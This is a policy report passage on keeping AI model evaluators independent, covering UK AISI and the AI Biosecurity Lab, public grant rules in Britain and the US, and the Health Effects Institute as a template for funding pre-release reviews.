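On 24 October 2026, less than two weeks after AISI regained access to American models, the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab backed by OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will use AI to detect outbreaks and other biological threats early and speed up work on vaccines and treatments.

The government will supply £100 million for the AI Biosecurity Lab. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Neither company is giving cash, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*. The announcement did not name a director, site or starting date.

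AISI has no stated role in the laboratory. The Cabinet Office mentions it only as an example of how to attract technical talent and work with some autonomy. The laboratory will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, which will give it more formal separation from ministers than AISI has. The laboratory is not supposed to review models before release, so OpenAI and Anthropic are not funding a reviewer of their own models.

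However, they are providing up to £200 million in services to a project that Narayan, the minister who fought for AISI's access to their models, has called a major new global institution. No public evidence suggests that the companies asked for anything in return. But if AISI found that one of their models gave dangerous help with biology, ministers would have a new reason to handle the finding gently, because publishing it could strain a partnership they had just celebrated.

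Credits cannot pay salaries, so a developer that withdrew them would not directly force anyone at the laboratory out of a job. The laboratory will have to pay its staff from its £100 million in public money. A developer also sets the price of its own credits, and supplying £100 million worth probably costs it much less than that. The headline figure of £300 million therefore overstates what the laboratory could buy if it could choose its suppliers freely.

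The larger risk is dependence on one company. A laboratory that has spent two years building its tools around that company's models would find it slow and expensive to switch if the company withdrew its credits. Credits could also influence which models a reviewer tests. If testing Claude is free and testing a rival's model costs £50,000 in fees, a reviewer with a tight budget will learn more about Claude than about the rival's model.

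Computing hardware carries less of this risk. In the same month, Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use, pledged $250 million of computing to British AI safety research. Researchers could use it to run any model they can download, whoever made it, but not to test an unreleased OpenAI model, which runs only where OpenAI allows.

### Rules or goodwill

AISI has a good record. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call it highly effective, and other countries have copied it. Its success arguably rests on more than passing political favour. The institute has survived changes of prime minister and governing party, and its budget has grown. Developers have a reason to cooperate because they get skilled testing for free. The Alignment Project had written criteria, a panel separate from the sponsors and checks for conflicts of interest, which would have made it harder for an official or contributor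 to get a favoured project funded.

But the rules mostly cover grants. In testing, almost everything that has gone well has depended on someone choosing to allow it. Ministers narrowed AISI's remit by announcement in 2025 and changed its parent ministry the same way in 2026. Anthropic broke no law when it withheld a model, and access returned because a British minister persuaded the White House. CAISSI, which is in a similar position, stopped publishing when officials told it to. British ministers have not told AISI to stop publishing, but no law prevents them from doing so.

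Goodwill therefore better explains AISI's testing record, though the institute has earned much of that goodwill through competent work. The arrangement will face a harder test when AISI has findings to publish that would embarrass both a developer and the minister who courted that developer.

Narayan said in his October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". He compared AISI's work to that of Britain's first factory inspectors, whom the government appointed in 1833 because earlier laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. AISI has plenty of inspectors but no law to enforce. Parliament could give it a right of entry, a deadline for publishing and a director whom ministers could not easily dismiss. Parliament has already limited ministers' influence over research decisions elsewhere, including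 at ARIA, the agency it created to fund risky science.

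## Public research grants: rules that separate ministers from research decisions

Governments had ways to fund research without choosing its results long before anyone tested AI models. Britain's Parliament wrote the main rule into law in 2017. The United States has relied more on custom and the wording of grant agreements, and since 2025 the Trump administration has shown how much of that protection a president can remove. A public programme of pre-release reviews could borrow from both systems, but it would need stronger terms than either now offers.

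### The Haldane principle

Richard Haldane, a British politician, recommended in a 1918 report that the government keep general research away from ministries whose own work might bias it. Later governments followed versions of this idea, known as the Haldane principle, though no law required it. When ministers reorganised research funding in 2017, members of the House of Lords worried about the power this would give ministers. Bournemouth University reported that, after long debates, the government proposed an amendment on the principle.

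The *Higher Education and Research Act 2017* defines the Haldane principle as the idea that decisions on individual proposals are "best taken following an evaluation" of their quality and likely impact, for example by peer review. The principle applies to money that a minister gives to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the body that runs Britain's research councils, but ministers still have a lot of power under the Act.

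| Decision | What the minister may do |
|---|---|
| UKRI's total grant | Set it, attach conditions, and reclaim money if UKRI breaks them |
| Division among the councils | Set it, but must publish the amounts |
| How UKRI spends the grant | Give directions, which UKRI must obey |
| Individual proposals to the science and humanities councils | Must "have regard" to the Haldane principle before setting conditions or giving directions |
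| Research that universities pay for from block grants | May not set conditions that refer to particular research programmes |

A minister who must "have regard" to a principle has to consider it but may depart from it for a good reason. The rule on block grants, which universities spend on research of their own choice, is much stricter. Any condition on these grants must also apply to every university, or to every university of a specified type, which makes it hard to punish a single university. A law on AI reviews could copy both parts of this rule, so that a minister could not attach conditions about a particular model or impose terms on only one evaluator.

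The Haldane principle does not cover Innovate UK, the UKRI council that supports businesses, so a company that sells AI tests has less protection from ministers' decisions than a university department that studies them. It does not cover AISI's own grants either, because the Act deals only with UKRI. The Alignment Project has a separate panel and selection board because AISI chose to set them up.

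Peer review at the science councils usually starts with several outside experts scoring a proposal and commenting on it in writing. The applicants may answer the comments. A panel then ranks the competing proposals, and the council funds them from the top of the list until the money runs out. A minister who wanted to stop the third-ranked project would have to get a council to abandon its procedure, and dozens of people would know. This is a deterrent, although it depends on those people being willing to object.

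### ARIA: independence without peer review

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has its own statute, passed in 2022. Ministers provide its budget and appoint its chair, but they may direct its work only on grounds of national security and may not dissolve it by regulation during its first ten years. ARIA is therefore an arm's-length body, which means the government funds it but ministers do not make its individual decisions. By contrast, Andy Burnham moved AISI to another ministry with an announcement.

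ARIA hires programme directors for a few years and lets them design programmes and choose projects on their own judgement, because its founders feared that committees would reject risky ideas. Neither ministers nor most other scientists take part in these decisions, which shows that peer review and independence from government are separate protections. ARIA is also exempt from Britain's Freedom of Information Act. A body that reviews AI models should not copy this exemption, because it would make interference harder for outsiders to discover.

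ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million, about as much as AISI spends in a year. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams from universities including Oxford, Edinburgh and York, as well as independent researchers. They are trying to prove mathematically that an AI system will behave safely in a particular setting. For a power grid, for example, researchers would model the grid mathematically and state precisely what must never happen to it. An AI controller would then need a proof, which a computer could check quickly, that it would keep the modelled grid within those limits.

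The proof would be only as reliable as the model of the grid, and the method is still far from being able to test a general-purpose chatbot. But researchers can do most of this work without an AI company's permission, so ARIA's legal protection is enough for Safeguarded AI. An equally independent agency that reviewed unreleased models would still have to ask the developers for access.

### Grants, contracts and open research in the United States

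The National Science Foundation (NSF) is a major funder of American university research, including computer science. In 2023, NSF and Coefficient Giving launched a $20 million programme on the safety of AI systems. NSF has traditionally asked at least three outside experts to judge each proposal on its scientific merit and its benefit to society. A programme officer then recommends which proposals to fund. Because officials make the final decision, the system has always depended on them taking the experts' advice seriously.

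Federal law distinguishes three kinds of agreement. An agency signs a contract to buy something for its own use. It gives a grant to support work of public benefit that it expects to leave to the recipient. A cooperative agreement has the same purpose as a grant, but the agency's staff expect to take a substantial part in the work.

An evaluator's freedom would depend heavily on whether it was funded by a contract, a grant or a cooperative agreement. If the Commerce Department paid for a test to help its officials decide whether to restrict a model, it would be buying a service, and the contract could let the department choose the tests and control the report. A grant to study the dangers of new models would give the evaluator more freedom. A cooperative agreement might suit tests for biological weapons risks, since government scientists could contribute secret knowledge, but they would also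 gain a say in which tests the evaluator ran.

American policy has favoured open publication since 1985, when President Ronald Reagan signed a directive on fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Under the directive, the government should leave such research unrestricted as far as possible, and classify it if national security requires secrecy. Classification is a formal step with rules and a responsible official, which prevents an agency from quietly asking a university to hold back an awkward paper.

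Pre-release review fits this policy badly. The directive distinguishes fundamental research from research whose results are restricted for commercial or security reasons, and developers normally insist on restrictions before showing anyone an unreleased model. An evaluator could accept a government grant that leaves it free to publish, then lose that freedom by signing the developer's confidentiality agreement. A public funder that wants an open report therefore has to consider the terms of both the grant and the confidentiality agreement.

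### The order of August 2025

On 7 August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to have senior political appointees review new grant awards. Agencies may keep peer review, but its recommendations must remain advisory. The appointees may not routinely defer to them, although such deference was the custom that had protected NSF's reviewers.

The order also told agencies to add termination-for-convenience clauses to their discretionary grants. Such a clause lets one side end an agreement even if the other has done nothing wrong. It is normal in government contracts, where an agency can cancel an order for goods it no longer needs and pay the supplier's costs so far. In a grant for AI evaluation, however, an official could use it to cut off an evaluator whose findings were inconvenient. *Grant Slam* (2025), a note to clients from the law firm Crowell & Moring,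 explains that agencies could end an award at once if it no longer served their priorities or "the national interest". The firm read the order as an admission that most existing grants did not allow this.

In May 2026 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and more than 40 agencies proposed making these instructions a binding regulation. Appointees would decide whether each competitive award "demonstrably" advanced the president's policy priorities, and nobody would review their decisions, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses*. The think tank opposes the rule and argues that an appointee could reject an applicant out of personal dislike and cite the president's priorities as the reason.

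OMB received almost half a million responses. Congress then blocked the rule until 11 December in a spending law that Trump signed on 2 September, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). The Senate had passed the law 90 to 6, which suggests that members of both parties disliked the rule or at least wanted to keep the government open. The campaign page *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science* warns that none of the proposed funding bills would extend the block. The 2025 order remains in force with or without the block.

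### Cancelled grants and the courts

Agencies had started cancelling grants before the order. In spring 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) ended hundreds of them. That June a federal judge called the terminations "void and illegal" (Waldman, 2025, *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration's Termination of NIH Grants Illegal*). Two months later the Supreme Court suspended the part of his judgment that restored the grants.

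In April 2025, NSF, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the National Endowment for the Humanities cancelled grants to University of California researchers. Their form letters said the work no longer fitted the agencies' priorities. The researchers sued, and a district judge divided them into two groups and ordered the agencies to restore both groups' grants. In *Thakur v. Trump* (2026), the Ninth Circuit upheld only part of that order.

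The part that survived covers researchers who lost grants because officials associated their work with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or environmental justice. The judges accepted that a government may define or close a grant programme. But it may not single out grants within an existing programme to suppress opinions it dislikes, and the judges thought these cancellations probably violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court declined to hear the administration's appeal on 16 November 2026. The value of the grants is unclear. *Supreme Court will not hear Trump administration's appeal regarding UC grant suspension* (Daily Bruin, 2026) gives $150 million, while *U.S. Supreme Court rejects Trump's effort to impose DEI policies* (Zinshteyn, 2026) gives roughly $1 billion.

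Researchers who complained only that the letters gave no proper explanation lost on appeal. The judges held that this was essentially a contract dispute over money, which probably belongs in the Court of Federal Claims. That court can generally award money but cannot order an agency to restore a grant.

This distinction would create a problem for an evaluator. Suppose its report embarrasses a company that the administration favours, and a month later the agency writes that the grant "no longer effectuates agency priorities". To get the grant back on free-speech grounds, the evaluator would have to prove that officials ended it to punish the evaluator for the report. The California researchers could point to public orders and announcements against DEI, but the motive is harder to prove when officials keep quiet about it. It is also uncertain whether a court would treat a test result as an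 opinion in the same sense.

Twenty states, three governors and the District of Columbia won broader protection in July 2026, when a judge limited a clause in the federal grant rules that lets agencies end an award if it "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". *State of New Jersey v. United States Office of Management and Budget* (Talwani, 2026) held that agencies may not use the clause to end a grant because of priorities they adopted after making the award. The plaintiffs counted at least 1,180 active grants at risk, worth more than $5.3 billion. The defendants included NSF and the Commerce Department, CAISSI's parent.

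The ruling is close to what an evaluator would want, because a government that funds a test of hacking skills could not later cancel the grant by declaring that hacking is no longer a priority. But the case concerned awards to the states, and Feldesman's *Court Ruling Limits Agencies' Power To End Grants Based on Changing Priorities* expects an appeal. A new regulation could also replace the clause that the judge interpreted.

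A grant recipient who wins in court may still have to wait for the money. In August 2026 another appeals court ruled against a mass freeze on Biden-era grants but held that judges could not force the agencies to pay them out (Guillén, 2026, *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants*). The California district court had found in 2025 that losing the grants would probably lead to layoffs and damage research already under way. Evaluators would be particularly vulnerable because their staff can easily find work at the developers.

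#### The effect on AI safety research

AI safety was not the main target of these cancellations, and they probably harmed some parts of the field more than others. According to the Ninth Circuit, NSF searched for keywords, and the grants it ended suggest that these included "equity", "diversity", "inclusion" and "justice". Such a search would catch a project on whether lending software treats black applicants fairly, but miss one on whether a model deceives its developers. Coefficient Giving and AISI also give discrimination a low priority, so researchers who lost NSF money for work on it would have had trouble replacing that money.

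In summer 2025 NSF also suspended grants on other subjects across the University of California, Los Angeles, in a dispute with the university, until a court ordered it to restore them. An AI safety researcher there could have lost funding for reasons unconnected with AI. Law360's *National Science Foundation Sued Over Plan To Defund Unit* reports that NSF also plans to phase out the office that funds 64% of American social science research, and that researchers have sued to stop it. Closing the office could reduce research on how chatbots persuade or mislead people. The free-speech argument that helped the California researchers may be less useful here, because a government has more freedom to close a whole programme than to cancel selected grants within it.

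### Four clauses for a public funding agreement

A government funding pre-release reviews could include the following terms in its agreement with each evaluator. The wording and numbers are illustrative.

| Subject | Draft clause |
|---|---|
| Freedom to publish | The evaluator decides what to publish and needs no official's approval. It may not accept access terms that let a developer block a finding. |
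| Government comment | The government may comment on a draft for 21 days. The evaluator may then publish, whether or not it has received comments. |
| Termination | The government may end the grant only for fraud, for a serious breach that the evaluator has not corrected within 60 days, or because the legislature has withdrawn the money. Neither a finding nor a new government priority is a reason to end it. |
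| Selection and peer review | Outside experts rank the applicants and decide on renewals. Other experts check the methods of each report. |

The publication clause would stop officials from suppressing a report, and its second sentence deals with the developer's confidentiality agreement. However, a developer might refuse access on those terms. The government could then publish the refusal, or make access a condition of selling the model to public bodies. The clause would also need an exception for details that would help an attacker. Following Reagan's directive, the government should have to classify the specific passages it withholds, a named official should give written reasons, and the evaluator should be free to say that something is missing.

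The time limit prevents officials from delaying publication, which is easier to excuse than banning it. If an evaluator sent its draft on 1 March, it could publish on 22 March even if ministries still disagreed about it. Without a limit, a pause can continue indefinitely, as it did when officials told CAISSI to stop publishing. Three weeks is enough to correct errors and identify real secrets. A developer about to launch a dangerous model may need a warning much sooner, so the evaluator should be able to share urgent findings with the developer and the authorities immediately. It should also publish a list of the changes officials requested, to discourage them from asking for a softer tone.

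The termination clause would prevent retaliation, but an evaluator with no money left could not enforce it. The government should therefore pay in advance and owe a fixed sum if it breaks the agreement. Suppose an evaluator has a three-year grant of $5 million a year, and a new minister cancels it after the first year. If the agreement guaranteed six months' costs, the evaluator would have $2.5 million to keep its staff together while it went to court or looked for other donors. The Court of Federal Claims would also suit this clause fairly well, because the evaluator would be claiming a definite sum.

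An American agency could not agree to this clause, because the 2025 order requires termination for convenience in discretionary grants. Congress would have to put the protection in the law that funds the programme. The clause that the states challenged applies only "to the extent authorized by law", so even the existing rules allow for such a law. In Britain a minister could sign such an agreement now, though an Act would bind that minister's successors more securely.

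Having an independent panel of experts select evaluators would stop a minister from choosing a lenient one or excluding a critical one. The panel's members must not have worked recently for the developers or the applicants, which is hard to arrange in such a small field. Specialists in computer security, biology and statistics from outside AI could fill some places. The panel should choose evaluators for several years at a time, because peer review of grants often takes months and a developer may offer access to a model only weeks before launch.

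The panel decides renewals because a government that could not cancel a grant might otherwise wait for it to expire. Peer review of each report catches mistakes such as METR's inflated first estimate for GPT-5.4. The people who chose the researchers should not review their report, because they would have a stake in its success. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, has separate committees for research and review for this reason.

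### The case for political control

These rules face a democratic objection, because taxpayers fund the research and can vote out a president but not a peer-review panel. Experts also have their own interests and tend to favour familiar methods and people they know. Trump campaigned against DEI programmes, so his supporters could reasonably ask why his administration should keep paying for research he had promised to end. If every grant lasted for years and no official could change or cancel it, a newly elected government would have to wait until halfway through its term to carry out its policies.

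This is a good argument for letting elected governments choose subjects and budgets. The 2017 Act, the *Thakur* judgment and the four clauses all allow that. A government could decide to spend $30 million on tests for hacking and biological weapons and nothing on fraud, or close the programme when the existing grants ended. It would have to defend either choice in public, and its opponents could promise voters something else.

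The argument for ministerial control is much weaker for research findings. Voters may disagree about whether the government should restrict a model that helps people make anthrax, but whether the model helps is a question of fact. If a minister controls the answer, voters are less able to judge the minister's policy. Most governments already accept this for official statistics. They decide how much to spend on measuring unemployment, but they are not supposed to alter the reported figures.

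Choosing the subjects of research still gives a government considerable influence. For example, the Haldane principle would not have stopped British ministers from removing bias as a topic from AISI's remit. A programme could reduce this influence by reserving part of its budget, perhaps a fifth, for questions that evaluators propose and the expert panel approves. With a budget of $30 million, $6 million would be available to study dangers that ministers had overlooked or preferred not to examine, and elected politicians would still choose the subjects for the other $24 million.

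## The Health Effects Institute: government and industry money behind an independent board

Rules for public grants have to restrain only one funder, but the Health Effects Institute (HEI), a Boston non-profit that studies air pollution, has two main ones. Since it opened in 1980, most of its money has come from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates vehicle emissions, and the companies that make the vehicles. Both help decide which subjects HEI studies, but neither can choose the researchers or change their findings.

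### Why two opponents paid for the same research

In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to make vehicle companies test how their emissions affected health. The companies and the EPA already got on badly, and each produced research mainly to defend its own position. In *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (2022), Daniel Greenbaum, then HEI's president, called this "dueling, defensive science" and said it did not advance understanding. Truck makers were also suspicious because they faced regulation for the first time in the 1980s, according to India Environment Portal's *We have to reduce the exposure of people to diesel exhaust*.

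The EPA's administrator and the heads of the car companies agreed in 1978 and 1979 that an independent body should do the research. Each side could expect its opponents to take that body's findings more seriously than research it had done itself. They split the core costs equally, and by the mid-1980s 24 vehicle and engine makers were contributing, according to *Air Quality Standards*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. The law already required the companies to do health research, so their contributions were not simply generosity.

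### The safeguards, from the board to the final report

The EPA's administrator and the main industry sponsors must both approve HEI's board, so neither side can appoint a director the other opposes. Board members may not be affiliated with any sponsor. The first chairman was Archibald Cox, a former Watergate special prosecutor.

Greenbaum explained at a 2022 workshop, summarised in the National Academies' *Protection of Research Integrity* (2023), that the board appoints two scientific committees without consulting the sponsors. The Research Committee invites proposals, selects studies with the help of outside experts and supervises the work. Its members must disclose conflicts of interest and may not work for the EPA or the main industry sponsors. The board gives the studies final approval after checking how the committee chose them.

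A Review Committee, which has no part in choosing or supervising studies, examines each study's final report with help from outside reviewers. HEI publishes the report with the committee's commentary on the study's strengths and weaknesses.

HEI publishes the results of every study it funds. Researchers must report all their analyses, including those that showed no effect, and may also publish in journals without HEI's approval. Some of the results have been awkward for one sponsor or the other. In one study, researchers exposed nearly 90 older adults to ozone and found few effects on the heart and blood vessels, which gave little support for stricter limits on those grounds. Three later studies, covering about 100 million people in the United States, Canada and Europe, linked fine-particle pollution to ill health even at very low levels, a result unwelcome to polluters.

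HEI does not recommend policies. Its board worries that if HEI called for a stricter limit, people would assume its later studies were meant to justify the recommendation. When a regulator or company quotes a study selectively, HEI writes to explain what the study found. Avoiding recommendations makes it easier for both sponsors to keep paying, but it also means HEI will not tell the public when a finding calls for action.

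### Reanalysing the Six Cities study

HEI's best-known work began with a dispute over two studies by other researchers. The Harvard Six Cities Study followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. A study using American Cancer Society data on 552,138 adults found a 17% difference between the most and least polluted cities. In 1997 the EPA relied partly on these results to set new limits on fine particles, which are small enough to get deep into the lungs.

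Critics suspected that smoking or lack of exercise explained some of the deaths, and pointed out that the pollution measurements covered only a few years. Industry representatives, members of Congress and some scientists wanted the data so that others could check the findings. But the researchers had promised to keep participants' personal information confidential. In April 1997 Harvard asked HEI to organise an independent reanalysis, and the American Cancer Society later did the same.

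#### Choosing the team and opening the data

HEI's board appointed nine experts to run the project. It excluded anyone affiliated with either study, but not everyone who had expressed an opinion on the new limits. The original researchers and their critics attended a workshop to discuss which objections the project should test. Thirteen teams applied to do the work, and the experts checked them for conflicts of interest, such as close collaboration with the original researchers, research meant to support one side, or a role in writing the EPA's review of the science. They chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

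The parties did not agree on access to the data until March 1998. According to the Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000), the original researchers kept ownership of their data. Krewski's team had to use a dedicated, secure computing facility and return or dispose of its copies afterwards. HEI could share the team's new data with its reviewers under confidentiality agreements.

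The agreement gave the original researchers a right to reply in the published report, and HEI had required the team to publish all its methods and results as a condition of the project. Harvard could protect its participants, but it could not decide what readers learned about its own work. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic can redact non-public information from some evaluators' reports, and that information often includes the evidence for a finding.

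#### What the reanalysts found

The team first checked a sample of the original records and repeated the calculations, then tried other methods and added information the original researchers had not used. The first row of the table gives relative risks, so 1.26 means a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city.

| Test | Effect on the link between fine particles and deaths |
|---|---|
| Repeat the original calculations | Six Cities: 1.28, against 1.26 originally. Cancer Society: 1.18, against 1.17 |
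| Add factors such as exercise, lung function and marital status | No material change in either study |
| Replace the Cancer Society study's pollution data with a newly assembled set | Essentially the same result |
| Allow for the fall in pollution during the Six Cities Study | Much weaker, but still statistically significant |
| Allow for similarities between nearby cities in the Cancer Society study | Somewhat weaker |
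| Add sulphur dioxide to the Cancer Society analysis | Weaker, with sulphur dioxide also linked to deaths |

The original researchers had made a few errors in handling the records, but correcting them barely changed the results. Other findings concerned how to interpret those results. Neighbouring cities often share weather, industries and habits, so treating each as separate evidence can make a result look more certain than it is. The link between fine particles and deaths was also stronger among people who had not finished high school.

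Krewski's team concluded that several pollutants might be contributing to the deaths, and HEI's reviewers agreed. But they warned that the adjustment for nearby cities might have been too strong. Fine particles spread over whole regions, so a method that removes regional differences may also remove some of the particles' real effect. An evaluator that publishes its own work without a separate reviewer could easily miss a problem like this.

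#### How each side received it

The reanalysis supported the EPA's use of the studies, and HEI timed it to inform the agency's next review of the limits. The original researchers published their comments in the same report. Opponents of the limits could still point to the weaker results with sulphur dioxide, but they could no longer plausibly claim that Harvard had miscalculated or hidden bad data.

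The dispute continued anyway. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Groundbreaking air pollution study marks 30 years* says that industries dependent on fossil fuels resisted the findings, although many later studies confirmed them. Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* describes hostile scrutiny from Congress and the EPA over "so-called secret science". In 2018, 18 years after HEI published its report, the EPA proposed restricting its use of studies whose data were not public. An independent check had settled whether the numbers were right, but opponents of the regulations could still object that they had not seen the data.

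Carmakers did not abandon HEI over the result, and 19 vehicle and engine makers were still sponsoring it in 2025. This is encouraging, but the reanalysis was not the hardest test of HEI's independence, because the findings supported the position of the EPA, one of its core funders, and were also costly for power companies, which were not.

### Influence over the agenda, and slow results

The sponsors most clearly influence which questions HEI studies. HEI writes a research plan every five years after consulting them, along with scientists, environmental groups and others. Its sponsors urged it to carry out the three studies of low pollution levels, so they sometimes ask for research whose results may hurt them. The greater risk is that a subject goes unstudied because both the EPA and carmakers would rather avoid it. If the EPA had failed to enforce a limit that carmakers were breaking, for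 example, neither would be keen to pay for research on the consequences.

Gary Ruskin, who runs the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, told the 2022 workshop that a partnership like HEI would be a "nonstarter" for food and chemicals. He said documents his group obtained showed Coca-Cola and other food companies using such partnerships to limit public policy. His evidence concerned other industries and does not show that carmakers have distorted HEI's work, but it is a good reason not to assume that a joint fund will behave like HEI just because its name sounds independent.

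At the same workshop, Lisa Bero, an editor for Cochrane, said that transparency does not guarantee independence and that independent investigators and funders should control research from beginning to end. HEI comes close to this standard once its committee has issued a call for proposals, but not when it decides what to study.

HEI is also slow. GAO found that it had completed only four projects in its early years and that 49 were still under way. The reanalysis took more than three years from Harvard's request to publication. Checking takes up much of this time. HEI's *RFA 25-2 Rosenblith Award*, a call for proposals from early-career researchers, divides the final 18 months of a contract into nine months of research, three of writing and six of revision.

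### Funding in 2025 and 2026

The Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* shows that the EPA and the motor industry no longer contribute equally to the institute's core work. Its figures cover financial years ending in June.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for the core air pollution programme | $4.3 million | $2.2 million |
| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.4 million | $5.1 million |
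| Industry contributions | $5.3 million | $5.3 million |
| Other income | $1.0 million | $0.6 million |
| Total income | $13.0 million | $13.3 million |
| Spending | $15.2 million | $15.7 million |

The EPA's total payments rose, but its core grants fell by almost half, to less than half of what industry gave HEI. The accounts do not explain the fall. The energy contracts pay for work on pollution from oil and gas production, so HEI cannot simply spend that money on vehicle research.

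HEI spent $2.5 million more than it received in 2025, mainly by using up money that funders had already given for particular purposes. Its unrestricted reserves rose slightly to $2.1 million, enough for about seven weeks of spending, so it has little protection if a large sponsor leaves.

In September 2025 the EPA awarded HEI a new core grant of $15 million over five years, according to federal award data on HigherGov. The EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) records $25 million in agency funding for 2015 to 2020, so the EPA's annual contribution has fallen from $5 million to $3 million before inflation. The award data show that the EPA has already committed the full $15 million, which should make HEI less dependent on each year's budget unless the agency ends the grant early.

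The EPA's budget is less secure. A spending bill for 2026 kept its science account nearly level, at $744 million, according to ECOS's *FY 2026 U.S. House and Senate Appropriations bill released* (2026). But for 2027, the White House asked Congress to cut the agency's budget by 52%, and the House Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed a 20% cut. The EPA has also moved to close its research office. NEHA (2026), an association of environmental health professionals, defended the office's long-term research in a March letter. The research office used to sponsor HEI, but HEI's new grant comes from the office that writes air pollution rules.

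#### When the payers stop disagreeing

The EPA may also have less use for HEI's findings. Feldscher (2026) reported in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that the agency decided in January 2026 to stop calculating the economic value of health benefits when it sets pollution limits. A study linking exhaust fumes to early deaths could still influence a limit, but the EPA would no longer put a dollar value on avoiding those deaths.

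The new grant's official goals include clean air, American "energy dominance" and protecting jobs in the car industry. Carmakers would presumably support the last goal. HEI's board is hard to capture because its funders distrust each other, and each can block directors who favor the other. But a joint fund cannot rely on its funders always having different aims. If the EPA came to share the industry's aims, both might approve the same lenient directors and avoid the same subjects. Nothing in HEI's recent reports suggests that this has happened, and its rules would still protect a study once it had begun.

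### What an AI version could copy

An AI institute could also have two payers with different interests. Governments want to know whether a new model could help hackers, and developers want to release it. If both had to approve the board, a developer could not fill it with former employees, and officials could not replace its members whenever they disliked a report. In 2026, White House advisers had much more influence than that over the US government's testing centre. But governments also want investment from AI companies, so the two might disagree too little. Giving a third group, such as insurers or foundations, a vote on the board would help.

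The cost would be manageable. HEI spent about $1.5 million in 2025 on choosing, supervising and reviewing studies, or 32 cents for every dollar it spent on research. Adding the same proportion to the review programme, estimated earlier at $26 million, would bring its cost to about $34 million a year. If the government paid half, the six companies in the White House accord would each pay about $2.8 million a year. They have less reason to pay than carmakers did in 1980, because no federal law requires them to have their models' dangers studied. Illinois's audit requirement could give them more reason from 2028.

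HEI's approach to confidential data would be most useful for checking claims that a developer or evaluator has already made. For example, outsiders cannot repeat METR's November estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. A second team could analyse the same records inside Anthropic, under terms like those Harvard accepted, and publish its own estimate with a reply from Anthropic. The work could take several months and still be useful, because the question will remain important for later models.

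#### Weeks instead of years

A pre-release review has to be much faster than HEI's normal process. If a developer offered access eight weeks before launch, an institute following that process would still be inviting proposals when the model was released. An AI institute would need to choose evaluators in advance, perhaps assigning them to models at random, and agree on standard access terms with each developer.

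It could also publish in two stages. The evaluators might test the model for six weeks and give reviewers one week to look for serious errors, leaving a week for the developer to respond. They would publish a short report by launch day, and the full report and commentary three months later. The quick check would miss some mistakes, and many people would already be using the model by the time the commentary appeared. But if a developer released a model every four months, HEI's usual six months for revisions would be longer than the time between releases.

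#### Too few people without ties

HEI's two committees had about 20 members in 2025, nearly all of them university scientists. Air pollution is an established field, so HEI can usually find experts who have not worked for a carmaker or the EPA. Krewski's team came from Canada, which made ties to Harvard and the EPA easier to avoid. Only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on AI evaluation, and many of them have worked for a developer, share its donors or hope it will invite them back. If 20 of the most independent experts joined similar committees for AI, they could not also do the testing.

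An AI institute could borrow HEI's approach to conflicts of interest. HEI excluded people who had worked on the disputed studies, but weighed other ties by how close and recent they were. Under similar rules, a statistician who left OpenAI five years ago might be allowed to review a test of its models, but someone negotiating a job there would not. If the institute published its reasons for each decision, outsiders could see whether it was relaxing its rules to find enough reviewers.

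#### Secrets that the report itself would reveal

HEI could publish its results in full because the confidential Harvard data were individual health records, which readers didn't need to see to understand that particles were linked to deaths. The details of a finding about an AI model can be dangerous, so an AI institute would have to keep some of them in a classified annex. Reviewers with security clearance could check the annex, but readers would have to trust those reviewers more than they trust HEI's.

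Krewski's team could also take copies of the data to its own secure facility. AI developers are unlikely to let an unreleased model leave their buildings, because a thief could sell it or remove its safeguards. Evaluators would therefore have to work inside the company, using its computers and relying on its staff, as METR did at OpenAI. An independent board could negotiate better terms than a small evaluator, since refusing the board would mean refusing every reviewer on its list. But a developer could still refuse unless reviewers had a legal right of access.

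### AI proposals that resemble HEI

Several people have proposed or started AI institutions with parts of this design. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a shared fund under independent management, which could also ease concerns about competing companies working together. Its assessors would need good security and a record of red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). They would choose from a set of approved methods developed with industry, academics and non-profits, whereas HEI's researchers can propose their own. A fixed set would make reviews faster and easier to compare, but a developer could prepare its model for those tests.

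The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) proposes an independent research body that would study incidents and whether safety frameworks constrain the developers who write them. Because the body would not need access to private models, it would avoid the hardest part of copying HEI, but it also could not review models before release. *AI Governance* warns that government bodies are politically fragile and that industry-funded ones drift towards consensus. HEI has lasted more than 45 years on government and industry money, although the fall in its EPA funding supports the warning about politics.

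KEYT reported that Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families, was launching the Youth AI Safety Institute to test AI tools and set safety benchmarks. The institute has industry support and a board of leaders in AI, education and health, and it describes itself as independent. But companies that fund a laboratory can threaten to withdraw their money if they dislike its results, and a respected board cannot replace that money. Carmakers had less leverage over HEI while the EPA provided half its funding.

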